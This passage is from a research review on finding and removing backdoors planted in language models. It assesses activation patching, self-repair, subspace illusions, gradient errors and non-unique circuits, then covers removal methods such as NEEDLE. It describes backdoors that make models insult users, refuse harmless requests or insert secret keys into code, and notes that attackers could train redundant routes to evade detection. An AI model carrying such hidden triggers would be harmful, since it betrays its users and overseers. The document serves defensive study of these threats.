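They also tested the methods on text that the models had memorised in pre-training, whose true location in the model is unknown. They removed the 0.5% of neurons that each method ranked highest and measured how much of the text the model could still reproduce. In GPT2-XL, accuracy on the target text fell by 57 percentage points with Hard Concrete and 46 with Zero-Out, while accuracy on other memorised texts fell by about 5 points with both. The five methods ranked in the same order as in the known-answer test. This is some evidence that removal tests can separate better methods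 from worse ones, even if they can't confirm that a particular list of neurons is correct.

A memorised sentence is only a rough stand-in for a backdoor. The test didn't require the model to avoid producing the sentence on similar inputs, and the training forced a whole sentence into very few weights. Recall was higher with 0.1% of the neurons than with 1%, possibly because the information was more concentrated. A backdoor may be harder to find if training can spread it across the whole model.

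### Forgetting without finding

Boglioni and colleagues built a larger successor to this test. They continued pre-training two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and personal details about invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a different random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all of the eligible weights.

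They then tested whether methods for making a model forget personal details change the weights that store those details. They scored how well each method's weight changes picked out these weights by ROC area, where 0.5 is chance. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the method SimNPO made the model forget email addresses almost as well as a method that was given the right weights in advance. But SimNPO's ROC area was only 0.515, compared with 0.915 for the informed method. None of the other methods located the weights well either.

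This is direct evidence that suppression can succeed yet miss where training stored the information. Missing it also had a practical consequence, because after further fine-tuning on other people's details, the model treated with SimNPO revealed more of the supposedly forgotten email addresses than the one treated with the informed method. But the two methods were equally resistant for phone numbers and driver's licences.

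The test in its present form can't measure how well activation patching works. Boglioni and colleagues chose individual weights at random, so every attention head and MLP block they included has about the same share of each group's weights, and a method that locates whole components has no correct component to find. They scored the weight changes made by forgetting methods, one of which targets layers suggested by earlier patching work, but they didn't run patching themselves.

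### Transformers built around a known mechanism

A researcher can also build a model around a known mechanism instead of adding information to a trained model. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. Every step of the program has a known place in the network, so researchers have a complete ground truth for testing interventions.

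Compiled models are very unlike trained ones, though. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in compiled models are zero, and that these models never store several features in overlapping directions, which trained models are thought to do. A method could do well on a compiled model just by picking out the parts that are not zero.

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to carry out the compiled programs in places they had chosen:

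1. They matched each attention head in the compiled model to a random head in the same layer of the new one, and each MLP block to the corresponding block. The new model also had spare heads.
2. They trained the new model to give the correct output on ordinary inputs.
3. They patched matched components in both models with activations from another input, and penalised the new model when its output differed from the compiled model's.
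4. They patched the spare components in the new model and penalised any change in its output.

The last step was essential because components outside the intended mechanism still affected the output without it. Using this step, Gupta and colleagues trained the models until they passed every patching check on held-out data.

These models are more realistic than compiled ones, but they suit patching unusually well because they are trained to respond to patches as the answer key predicts. The penalty for spare components, as Gupta and colleagues define it, applies to one component at a time, so it might not prevent two spare components from backing each other up. When Gupta and colleagues used zero ablation, some spare components affected the output, which they say could mean that the answer key isn't entirely correct or that zero ablation is unreliable.

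Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the models to compare methods for finding edges, the connections through which one component's output enters another. ACDC, which tests edges one by one and discards those whose removal makes little difference, had a significantly higher ROC area than edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects from gradients. ACDC also beat two methods that learn masks. It did not differ significantly from EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages gradients over several steps. These models had very small gradients, possibly because of how they were trained, and this may have put plain EAP at a disadvantage.

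### Exact patching below chance

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They trained a similar model to do the name task with a known mechanism and scored each method's ranking of the edges. They also tested the methods on ordinary models, using a measure called CMD. They kept only the highest-ranked edges, patched all the others, and measured how far the model's behaviour departed from normal. CMD is the average departure over lists of different lengths, so 0 is best.

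| Method | How it works | ROC area, known mechanism | CMD, GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact edge patching | Patches every edge separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP | Estimates patches from one gradient | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Averages gradients between two inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, activations | Averages gradients between two sets of activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
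| UGS | Learns a mask over the edges | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | Compares vectors, without intervening | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Exact patching had the best CMD in GPT-2 small but the worst ROC area in the model with a known mechanism. The scores come from different models, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a good behavioural score evidently doesn't guarantee a good known-answer score. A method that doesn't intervene matched one version of EAP-IG on the known mechanism, despite doing far worse on CMD.

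Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor result. Exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests each edge independently, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. The second reason can't fully explain the result, because EAP also treats edges independently and scored 0.73. An ROC area of 0.28 is also well below the 0.5 expected from a random ranking, and reversing the ranking would raise it to 0.72. Something systematic may have lowered the ranking of the correct edges, such as the way the scoring treats edges with negative effects.

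The known-answer column comes from a single small model, and its random rankings were off their expected score of 0.5 by 0.06, so a difference such as 0.71 against 0.74 means little. Gupta and colleagues' comparison covers more models and favours a method that uses real interventions, so *MIB* is not enough to conclude that gradient estimates are better than patching. Neither comparison shows that a ranking can be trusted just because all its scores came from exact interventions.

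Combining methods may help. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that some of the most effective entries in a competition on the same benchmark averaged the results of several methods or filtered out components whose contributions were unstable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that different combinations of method and output measure find different parts of the mechanism for the name task in GPT-2 small, and none finds all of it.

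### When the score prefers the wrong list

A search can also fail because the researcher uses a bad score to choose between lists. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on ten of the InterpBench models. They swapped some of the built-in mechanism's connections for others, producing altered lists of the same length. They then scored every list for faithfulness, meaning how closely the model's output matches the original when they replace everything outside the list.

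To judge the scores, Geng and colleagues measured how often each list reproduced the model's answers on new prompts, using activations from other inputs as the replacements. The built-in mechanisms did so at least 97% of the time. The researchers counted an error whenever the list with the higher faithfulness score reproduced fewer answers.

When faithfulness was also scored using activations from other inputs, at most 9.3% of comparisons with the built-in mechanism went wrong in any model, and the preferred list was worse by less than half a percentage point on average. Errors were much larger with zero ablation. In one model, 72% of comparisons went wrong, and the preferred list reproduced 61 percentage points fewer answers on average.

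Errors were more common among lists that real search methods produced for four tasks in ordinary language models. Even with activations from other inputs, the worse list scored higher on faithfulness in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. Nobody knows the true mechanism in those models, so "worse" refers only to behaviour. A backdoor researcher who picks the most faithful of several candidate lists could make the same mistake and have no way to notice it.

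### Where weights changed and where the behaviour runs

The tests above use two kinds of answer key. *Tracr* and InterpBench specify the components that carry out a behaviour, whereas Chang and colleagues and Boglioni and colleagues specify the weights that training changed. These can be different places, as a network with two steps shows:

h = w₁x

y = w₂h

Consider a network with h = w₁x and y = w₂h, where x is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Originally, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the output y is always 0. An attacker changes w₂ to 3, and the trigger now gives y = 3. Although only w₂ changed, setting h to 0, its value when the trigger is absent, also stops the backdoor. An ablation study would correctly find that the backdoor needs both steps, but the first step would be scored as a false positive if the answer key listed only the changed weight.

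Patching from the original network into the altered one, with the trigger present in both, separates the two questions. Copying h has no effect because h is 1 in both networks, while copying y removes the backdoor. This patch can rule out components before the change, but components after it may also behave differently because their inputs have changed.

A successful edit is weak evidence that the edited layer is where the model normally produces the behaviour. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that causal tracing, a form of activation patching, doesn't indicate which layer to edit to change a fact that a model has learned. *Behemoth* (2026), which used models trained entirely on synthetic facts, found that patching identified the blocks where one direct editing method, ROME, worked best. But for fine-tuning, the final blocks were the better choice, because changing them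 did less damage to the model's other knowledge.

### The missing test on an edited backdoor

Backdoors planted by weight editing would make a natural known-answer test, but no published study appears to have checked whether patching finds them. BadEdit is particularly suitable because Li and colleagues could use it to put the same backdoor in many different layers, so a method that always points to the same layers would fail the test.

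Such a test could use a harmless behaviour, such as a wrong label on a film review, and go as follows:

1. One team prepares a set of models with edits in randomly chosen layers, along with some unedited copies, and keeps the locations secret.
2. The same team checks the answer key by restoring the original weights, one matrix at a time and in combination. If the backdoor survives when a matrix returns to its original state, that matrix isn't necessary.
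3. A second team, which knows the triggers but not the locations, patches every MLP block and attention head, both at the trigger and at later positions. It uses similar nonsense words as control inputs.
4. The second team submits a ranked list for each model before it sees the key.

The two teams would have to agree beforehand on how to score components that the backdoor needs but the edit didn't change, such as the heads that carry the trigger's effect to the end of the review. The fairest approach is probably to score only the MLP blocks at the trigger's position against the key, and to report the heads separately. The teams would also have to account for chance. If every edit covers three neighbouring layers between layers 15 and 35, a random guess within that range would hit an edited layer about one time in seven.

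Patching would also need to outperform simpler methods. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes a way to distinguish edited from unedited weight matrices by analysing only the matrices, without the original model or any details of the edit. If that also works on backdoors planted by editing weights, patching may be unnecessary for finding the change, though it could still show how the rest of the model uses it.

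Even a perfect score would only show that interventions can locate a compact change in a few matrices. A backdoor like the French switch develops over a long pre-training run in which every weight can adapt to it. An intermediate test could use the method of Boglioni and colleagues but assign the planted behaviour to whole attention heads and MLP blocks instead of scattered weights. The rest of the model would keep training on ordinary text, so other components could adapt to the backdoor as it developed, and the experimenter would still know which components had learned from the poisoned examples.

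## Why can an intervention point to the wrong component?

In the known-answer tests, even exact patching sometimes ranked the wrong connections highly. Redundancy explains some errors of this kind, but they can also occur because later layers react to the intervention itself, a patch works through a route the model doesn't normally use, gradient estimates are far off, or several sets of components explain the same behaviour equally well. The experiments below all studied ordinary behaviours, so any conclusions about backdoors are inferred from them.

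### Later layers make up for what is missing

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. A layer's direct effect is how much its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers respond. On 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, since ablation also deprives later layers of an input they may depend on.

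Two responses accounted for the difference. When one attention layer was ablated, a later one contributed more to the answer, and late MLP blocks that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that directly contributed 1.0 would appear to contribute only 0.3. This effect, called self-repair, differs from the simple redundancy described earlier, where both components are fully active from the start, because a later component changes what it does after the first is removed.

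Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads, in several model families and on general training text. They define it as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head raised the logit. Researchers therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every measured effect by a constant.

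Some of this self-repair requires no response from any other head or MLP block. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

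Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets almost two fifths of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough indication.

In other cases it isn't clear that the ablation gives the wrong answer. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by just 0.3. This drop accurately measures the head's net effect but understates its direct contribution. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the component that acts in the intact model is responsible, or those that take over after the ablation.

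Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that cancellation is common even without an intervention. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When they removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer often wrote something in the same direction as the missing contribution, though they caution that this may be a separate mechanism from the cancellation. They found no cancellation in GPT-2. Much of the standard advice on patching is based on GPT-2, so it may not transfer fully to newer models.

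To reduce these errors, Rushing and Nanda suggest using path patching, holding the scale fixed during the ablation, or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the scale most. Another check, taken from McGrath and colleagues' procedure, is to recompute the direct effect of every later component after each ablation. Any component whose effect has grown is a candidate for removal together with the ablated one. Self-repair may also harm a search less than one would expect from these figures. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate often leaves them at the top of the ranking.

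For a backdoor, rescaling is probably a minor problem. It multiplies all the logits by roughly the same factor, so if an ablation makes English more likely than French, rescaling can't reverse that. It can still distort small effects measured in logits.

Whether other components compensate for an intervention probably depends on which stage of the backdoor it targets. Only the poisoned examples trained the model to recognise the trigger, so it seems less likely to have spare components for that unless the poisoning created them. But ordinary training may leave spare routes for producing the output, as Lasnier and colleagues suggested for French. Self-repair through such routes could also be why Llama's fixed refusal survived the removal of its eight highest-scoring heads. The attack success rates can't confirm this, because they don't measure whether other heads began to contribute more.

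### A patch can open a route the model doesn't use

Researchers often patch only one direction in a component's activation, hoping to isolate a single piece of information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) showed that such a patch can have the intended effect for the wrong reason.

Their example is a network with one input, x, and three hidden neurons. The first and third neurons (h₁ and h₃) copy x, and the second (h₂) is always 0. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only the third neuron contributes to the output. The first carries the right information but has no effect on the output, and the second could change the output but no input activates it.

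Now suppose a researcher patches from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two neurons equally. The patch is

patched activation = old activation + (difference between the two activations · v) v

The difference is (4, 0, 4), and its component along v is (2, 2, 0). Adding this to the old activation gives the third row of the table:

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
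|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 1, patched along v | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| x = 1, first two neurons fully replaced | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The patch along v achieves 100% recovery without changing the only working neuron. The patch uses the information in the first neuron to switch on the second. Replacing both neurons completely has no effect, because the second stays at its usual value of 0.

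Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing the right name. They used distributed alignment search, which learns the direction that best produces a desired output when patched. In the MLP block of layer 8, patching the learned direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero, patching reduced the preference by only 13.5%. Patching the whole block slightly increased it.

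A further test computed the patch's effect with random weights in place of the block's own. The search still found a direction that worked, and its effect was even larger. The result evidently depended more on the block's position in the model than on anything the block had learned.

By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reduced the preference by 140.7%, which means it usually reversed the preference. Removing the ignored part of the direction lowered the reduction only to 127.5%. The heads that earlier research had identified as the source of the information also wrote to this direction. Makelov and colleagues therefore don't reject subspace patching in general.

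*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to the word "illusion" and to the test behind it. (Geiger is an author of both papers.) The reply applies the test to the third neuron in the small example, which everyone agrees is a correct answer. The neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0.4, 0.2). The first part has no effect on the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching the whole direction changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching only the second part changes it to 1.8. The second part produces only 20% of the full change, so the test rejects the correct neuron.

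The misleading direction v keeps 40% of its effect under the same calculation, so the test scores it higher than the correct direction. Wu and colleagues add that the original code rescales the remaining part to length 1 before patching, which they expect to make matters worse. In this example, however, rescaling brings the output to 5 for both directions, so the test scores them equally. With or without rescaling, losing part of its effect isn't enough to show that a direction is misleading.

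They also argue that the GPT-2 result is weak. The patch in the MLP block changed the logit difference by 46.7% but reversed the model's choice in only 4.2% of cases, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. In the original paper's factual recall experiments, the search learned each direction from a single pair of facts, so it could simply have learned to write the desired answer.

These objections weaken the null result from the test, but they don't explain why patching the whole MLP block failed or why random weights worked. The disagreement is partly about purpose. Wu and colleagues regard any direction with a causal effect as a real fact about the network. But someone locating a backdoor wants to know which components the trigger uses, so a route that only the patch activates is a wrong answer for them.

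To help check whether an intervention has found the right component, a researcher can patch the whole component as well as the direction, test learned directions on new prompts, and look for earlier components that write to the direction when the trigger is present. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, because the model's computation cannot bypass a patch there.

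An intervention is probably more likely to point to the wrong component when the backdoor has a fixed output, such as a single refusal sentence. A search trained to produce that sentence can succeed by finding any direction that writes it, whether or not the trigger uses that direction. A backdoor's components should also be inactive on ordinary text, so a direction that looks dormant on clean prompts may still be the one the backdoor uses. The researcher has to check whether the trigger activates it.

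### Gradient estimates fail where the response bends

Attribution patching relies on a constant slope, and Zhang and Wang measured how large the resulting errors are. They write the error as

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here δ is the change in activation, and H describes how the slope of the response changes. Suppose the activation is a single number, the slope is 3, δ is 2 and H is −1. The ordinary estimate is 3 × 2 = 6. The correction is ½ × (−1) × 2² = −2, so the corrected estimate is 4.

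One study found that most of the error in its patching estimates came from how the rest of the network responds, rather than from curvature at the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with local curvature alone made them much less accurate.

Zhang and Wang compared methods by their average error in estimating the effects of the five components with the largest measured patching effects, as a share of the range of true effects. The table shows some of the results (in %). The five-step method splits the patch into five smaller changes and corrects each one.

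| Model | Task | Gradient estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Choosing a name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Choosing a name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M | Choosing a name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Recalling a fact | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M | Recalling a fact | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

The correction helped greatly in some cases and hardly at all in others. In Pythia-410M, the one-step version doubled the error on the name task because the change in activation was too large for a single correction. On factual recall, even five steps left errors of 49% and 64%. The control inputs for this task contained a random word, which may have produced unusually large changes in activation, although five steps reduced Llama's error from 19.5% to 6.5% on the task of completing a sentence with a later year, which also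 used random replacements.

These errors can change which components a researcher investigates. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its gradient estimate, which was too small by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved the head up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. In the one-number example, this is 2/6 = 0.33. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large. The score is more useful for choosing which components to patch properly than for deciding which estimates are wrong.

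Gradient errors probably matter more for a backdoor that works like a switch, where nothing happens until the trigger is complete and further evidence then makes little difference. The slope and curvature are both close to zero on either flat part of this response, so the correction adds almost nothing. Some backdoors may respond less sharply. The French trigger, for example, usually still works when its words are reordered. Researchers could test how sharply a backdoor responds by gradually moving a component's activation from its control value to its triggered value and plotting the output.

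Even a perfect correction would only reproduce the result of patching one component at a time, including any errors caused by redundancy and self-repair. So it is still worth patching random groups of low-scoring components, as Kramár and colleagues do.

### Several lists can be equally good

The discussion of errors so far has assumed that there is one correct answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation can meet the usual standards. They trained networks small enough that they could check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

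Many parts of this network could each compute XOR perfectly on their own, and the neurons in each part had several valid interpretations. When Méloux and colleagues started from a proposed algorithm instead, two different algorithms matched the network perfectly under interventions, each in several places. The search was exhaustive and the scores were perfect, so neither noise nor a poor search method can explain the result.

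They suggest that a unique explanation may not be necessary if, for example, the aim is only to predict or control what a network does. Someone monitoring a backdoor might accept any list of components that predicts it, but an auditor still has to rule out a second route.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines the problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by writing "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers divided words into four bands, from rare to common, and ran the ACDC search three times on each band and three times on a mixture. Across five models, this produced 75 circuits, each a list of components and the connections between them.

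The circuits for rare and common words looked different, and those for rare words were larger. The researchers conclude that the search was choosing among interchangeable connections, and that small differences in the input affected which ones it kept. The difference between the circuits is therefore not good evidence that the model copies rare words by a different mechanism. Connections found with one frequency band also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within a single band also produced different circuits.

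The choice of test also had a large effect on a circuit's measured accuracy. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when the test kept every outgoing connection from any component in the circuit, rather than only the connections listed in it. Most of the backdoor studies removed or restored whole heads and layers, so a good score in those studies doesn't show which of a head's connections the backdoor uses.

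In another experiment relevant to triggers, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue, and to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer when given another. They first confirmed by ablation that the two rules relied on different components in six of the models. The same search then found circuits that differed in both structure and function. So the method can detect a switch between mechanisms, at least in small models where the mechanisms are clearly separate. The French trigger is a harder case because it shares components with ordinary French.

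The three maps of that trigger could disagree partly because some components are interchangeable, but the studies also tested different parts of the model. A fairer comparison would test each study's list of components on the others' prompts and controls. Within a single study, researchers can repeat the search with different triggered prompts and control inputs and keep the components that appear in most runs.

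Non-uniqueness probably matters more for backdoors than for ordinary behaviours when the purpose is security, because an attacker could deliberately train several routes to the same output. Components that appear in only a few runs may be noise to someone studying the main mechanism, but they deserve an auditor's attention because they could be the first sign of a second route.

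## Can a located backdoor be removed without damaging the model?

Removing a backdoor is a natural test of whether a search located it correctly, because researchers who know which components it depends on should be able to remove it without changing the rest of the model. The test is imperfect because editing other components can also remove the backdoor, and even a correctly located edit can damage the model's other abilities.

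### Edits that work in the wrong place

The best-known evidence concerns facts rather than backdoors. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, could complete correctly. It used causal tracing to measure how much of each fact could be restored from each layer. It then used the editing method ROME to replace the fact with a false one, editing one layer at a time. If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, edits should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. At layer 6, the usual target for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

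Part of this could be a ceiling effect. ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But the researchers also tested other editing methods and kinds of edit, including erasing a fact, which is the closest to removing a backdoor. Across all these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The researchers suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers have written to the residual stream, so many layers could hold a fact even though only some do.

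In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found that apparent evidence of location can depend on how the model is edited. They used probes on a 7-billion-parameter chat model to pick the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to the outputs of these heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. But when they trained the best edit they could find for each set, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to fine-tuning without any restriction to particular heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own.

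A comparison with random heads can therefore be misleading if the edit favours the chosen heads. Wang and Veitch point out that the original method used the same activations to choose the heads and to build the vectors. Yu and colleagues' backdoor vector has a similar weakness, because they used triggered activations both to rank the heads and to build the vector. Ablation is somewhat better evidence than a trained edit, since it removes a component's contribution instead of training a new one.

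Even if edits in several places can each stop a behaviour, some may be easier to undo than others. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes editing the MLP layers that look up a fact, rather than the later components that extract it for the answer, because an adversary might find another way to extract a fact that is still in the residual stream. The equivalent for a backdoor would be to stop the model from recognising the trigger instead of blocking the planted output.

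### Components that the model also needs

*Fine-Pruning* (2018) describes an early way of removing backdoors by ablation. The defender assumes that the backdoor uses neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, deletes those neurons, and then fine-tunes the network to repair any damage. This usually stopped the backdoor completely when its trigger was meant to produce one particular wrong answer. For a traffic-sign classifier whose trigger was meant to produce any wrong answer, the attack success rate fell from 99% to 29%.

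An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into neurons that the network also uses for clean inputs. Fine-pruning lowered the success rate of this version of the traffic-sign attack from 90% to 37%. Fine-tuning alone worked about equally well against the pruning-aware attacks, so deleting the inactive neurons contributed little there.

Backdoors can also share components with useful behaviour without the attacker planning it, as the French switch does with ordinary French. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested whether this kind of overlap makes removal more harmful. They trained six small language models on Wikipedia, reserving one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. The share of training during which biology articles could change only these components ranged from 0%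 to 100% across the models, so the models kept biology separate from other subjects to different degrees.

They then used three methods to make each model forget biology. Under two of the methods, the models with the least overlap lost about a quarter as much performance on other subjects as the ordinarily trained model did for the same amount of forgetting. Under the third, the loss was only 1.3 times smaller, and the error ranges overlapped. The special training may have changed more than the overlap, but the data and the forgetting methods were the same throughout. Even when a researcher locates a backdoor accurately, the damage from removing it probably also depends on how the model happened to learn it.

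### NEEDLE: removing one direction from the weights

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, found that a backdoor can overlap with the directions in activation space that make a chat model refuse harmful requests. Their method, NEEDLE, removes the backdoor's direction from the weights and protects the refusal directions:

1. **Backdoor direction.** They ran 100 prompts with and without the trigger and averaged the residual stream over the tokens of the replies. They subtracted the ordinary average from the triggered one, removed whatever part of the difference pointed along the ordinary average, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction b for each layer.
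2. **Refusal directions.** They compared replies in which the model refused harmful requests with replies in which it complied. The average difference gives one direction, and the three directions along which the individual pairs varied most give the others.
3. **Weight edit.** In layers 12 to 34, they changed the matrices through which the attention heads and the MLP block write to the residual stream.

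The edit has to satisfy two constraints. The matrices must no longer write anything along b, and whatever they write along the refusal directions must stay the same. To meet both, Kim and colleagues first subtract from b its components along the refusal directions, which leaves a vector u. The effect of the edit on anything a matrix writes is

new output = old output − (b · old output) u / |u|²

Suppose the only refusal direction is (1, 0), the backdoor direction b is (0.6, 0.8), and a component writes (5, 5). Then b · (5, 5) = 7. Removing the backdoor direction without protecting refusal would give (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), so the refusal component would fall from 5 to 0.8. The protected edit instead changes the output only along u, the part of b perpendicular to the refusal direction. Here u is (0, 0.8), |u|² is 0.64, and the new output is (5, −3.75). The refusal component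 is still 5, and the component along b is 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 3.75 = 0. The more b overlaps with refusal, the shorter u becomes and the larger the change has to be. If b lay entirely within the refusal directions, u would be zero and no such edit would exist.

Editing one layer changes the input to the next. Kim and colleagues therefore edited the layers one at a time, from the lowest up, and after each edit they slightly adjusted the MLP's output matrix to restore the original refusal components.

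NEEDLE was tested on Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, each with six separately planted backdoors. The backdoors made the models insult the user, refuse harmless requests or insert a secret key into computer code, and each behaviour had two versions with different triggers. NEEDLE reduced the mean attack success rate from 99.50% to 1.67% in Gemma and from 99.08% to 5.00% in Qwen. General ability fell by less than 1% on average in both models. Fine-tuning on ordinary examples with the trigger inserted, which requires the same knowledge of the trigger as NEEDLE, left mean success rates of about 29% and 30%.

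The next table shows the effect of protecting refusal for one of Gemma's insult backdoors. Before the edit, the model gave harmful answers to 47.5% of harmful requests.

| Version of the edit | ASR (%) | Change in harmful answers (points) | Loss of general ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection for refusal | 5.5 | +14.01 | 0.26 |
| One refusal direction protected | 2.0 | +11.62 | 0.67 |
| Full method, layers 12 to 34 | 3.0 | +5.83 | 0.21 |
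| Full method, layers 1 to 22 | 0.0 | +2.48 | 3.45 |
| Full method, all 34 layers | 0.0 | +2.08 | 4.05 |

Without protection, the edit removed most of the backdoor but made the model considerably less safe. The full method reduced this side effect but did not eliminate it. The planted refusal was the hardest behaviour to remove, and it still succeeded 11.5% and 15.5% of the time in Qwen's two versions. In one of Gemma's versions, the share of harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 15.9%. Qwen's share fell by an average of 3.7 percentage points after the edits, but only because it fell by 28.5 points for one backdoor. It rose by an average of about 1.2 points across the other five.

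Kim and colleagues scored the planted refusal by counting a wide range of refusal phrases, which avoids the main problem that the reproduction of *Backdoor Attribution* found with that paper's exact-sentence measure. For the insults and the secret key, however, the score shows only that the planted words are missing. The tests of general ability used prompts without the trigger, so they don't show how well the model responds when the trigger is present.

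### Good removal without a small mechanism

NEEDLE needs triggered prompts to calculate the backdoor direction, so it works only once somebody has found the trigger. Kim and colleagues call this its main limitation. They also leave open whether later fine-tuning could restore a removed backdoor.

The method doesn't identify a small set of responsible components either. It edits the attention and MLP outputs in 23 of Gemma's 34 layers. Editing layers 1 to 22 removed the insult backdoor too. The essential part could be in layers 12 to 22, which both edits cover, but testing this would require editing only those layers.

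The direction may represent the planted output more than the recognition of the trigger. For the insults and the secret key, Kim and colleagues measured it while the model was already writing the planted reply. When they converted the directions into words, they got "stupid" and "idiots" for Gemma's insults, and "KEY" and "PRIVATE", along with pieces of the trigger, for its code backdoors. They also measured the insult direction at the last token of the prompt, before the reply began. Removing that direction, without protecting refusal, left the backdoor's success rate at 100% in Gemma and 9% in Qwen. The direction from the full reply is useful for causal interventions on the backdoor, but finding the components that detect the trigger would require other experiments.

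### Removing one backdoor can suppress others

Training a model to ignore one backdoor can also suppress others, as Bouger and colleagues found with the German and French switches. They continued training for 20 steps on ordinary text, inserting the target backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples and leaving the original English after it. Across six models, this often weakened the other backdoors, while scores on three standard benchmarks mostly stayed within about a point of the backdoored model's.

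The effect of removing one backdoor on the others depended on the type of backdoor. The two that made the model write a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", mostly survived the removal of other types, but removing these two weakened some of the others. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, removing either of the language-switching backdoors planted during pre-training also removed the other and weakened a backdoor for lower-case text that Bouger and colleagues had added later.

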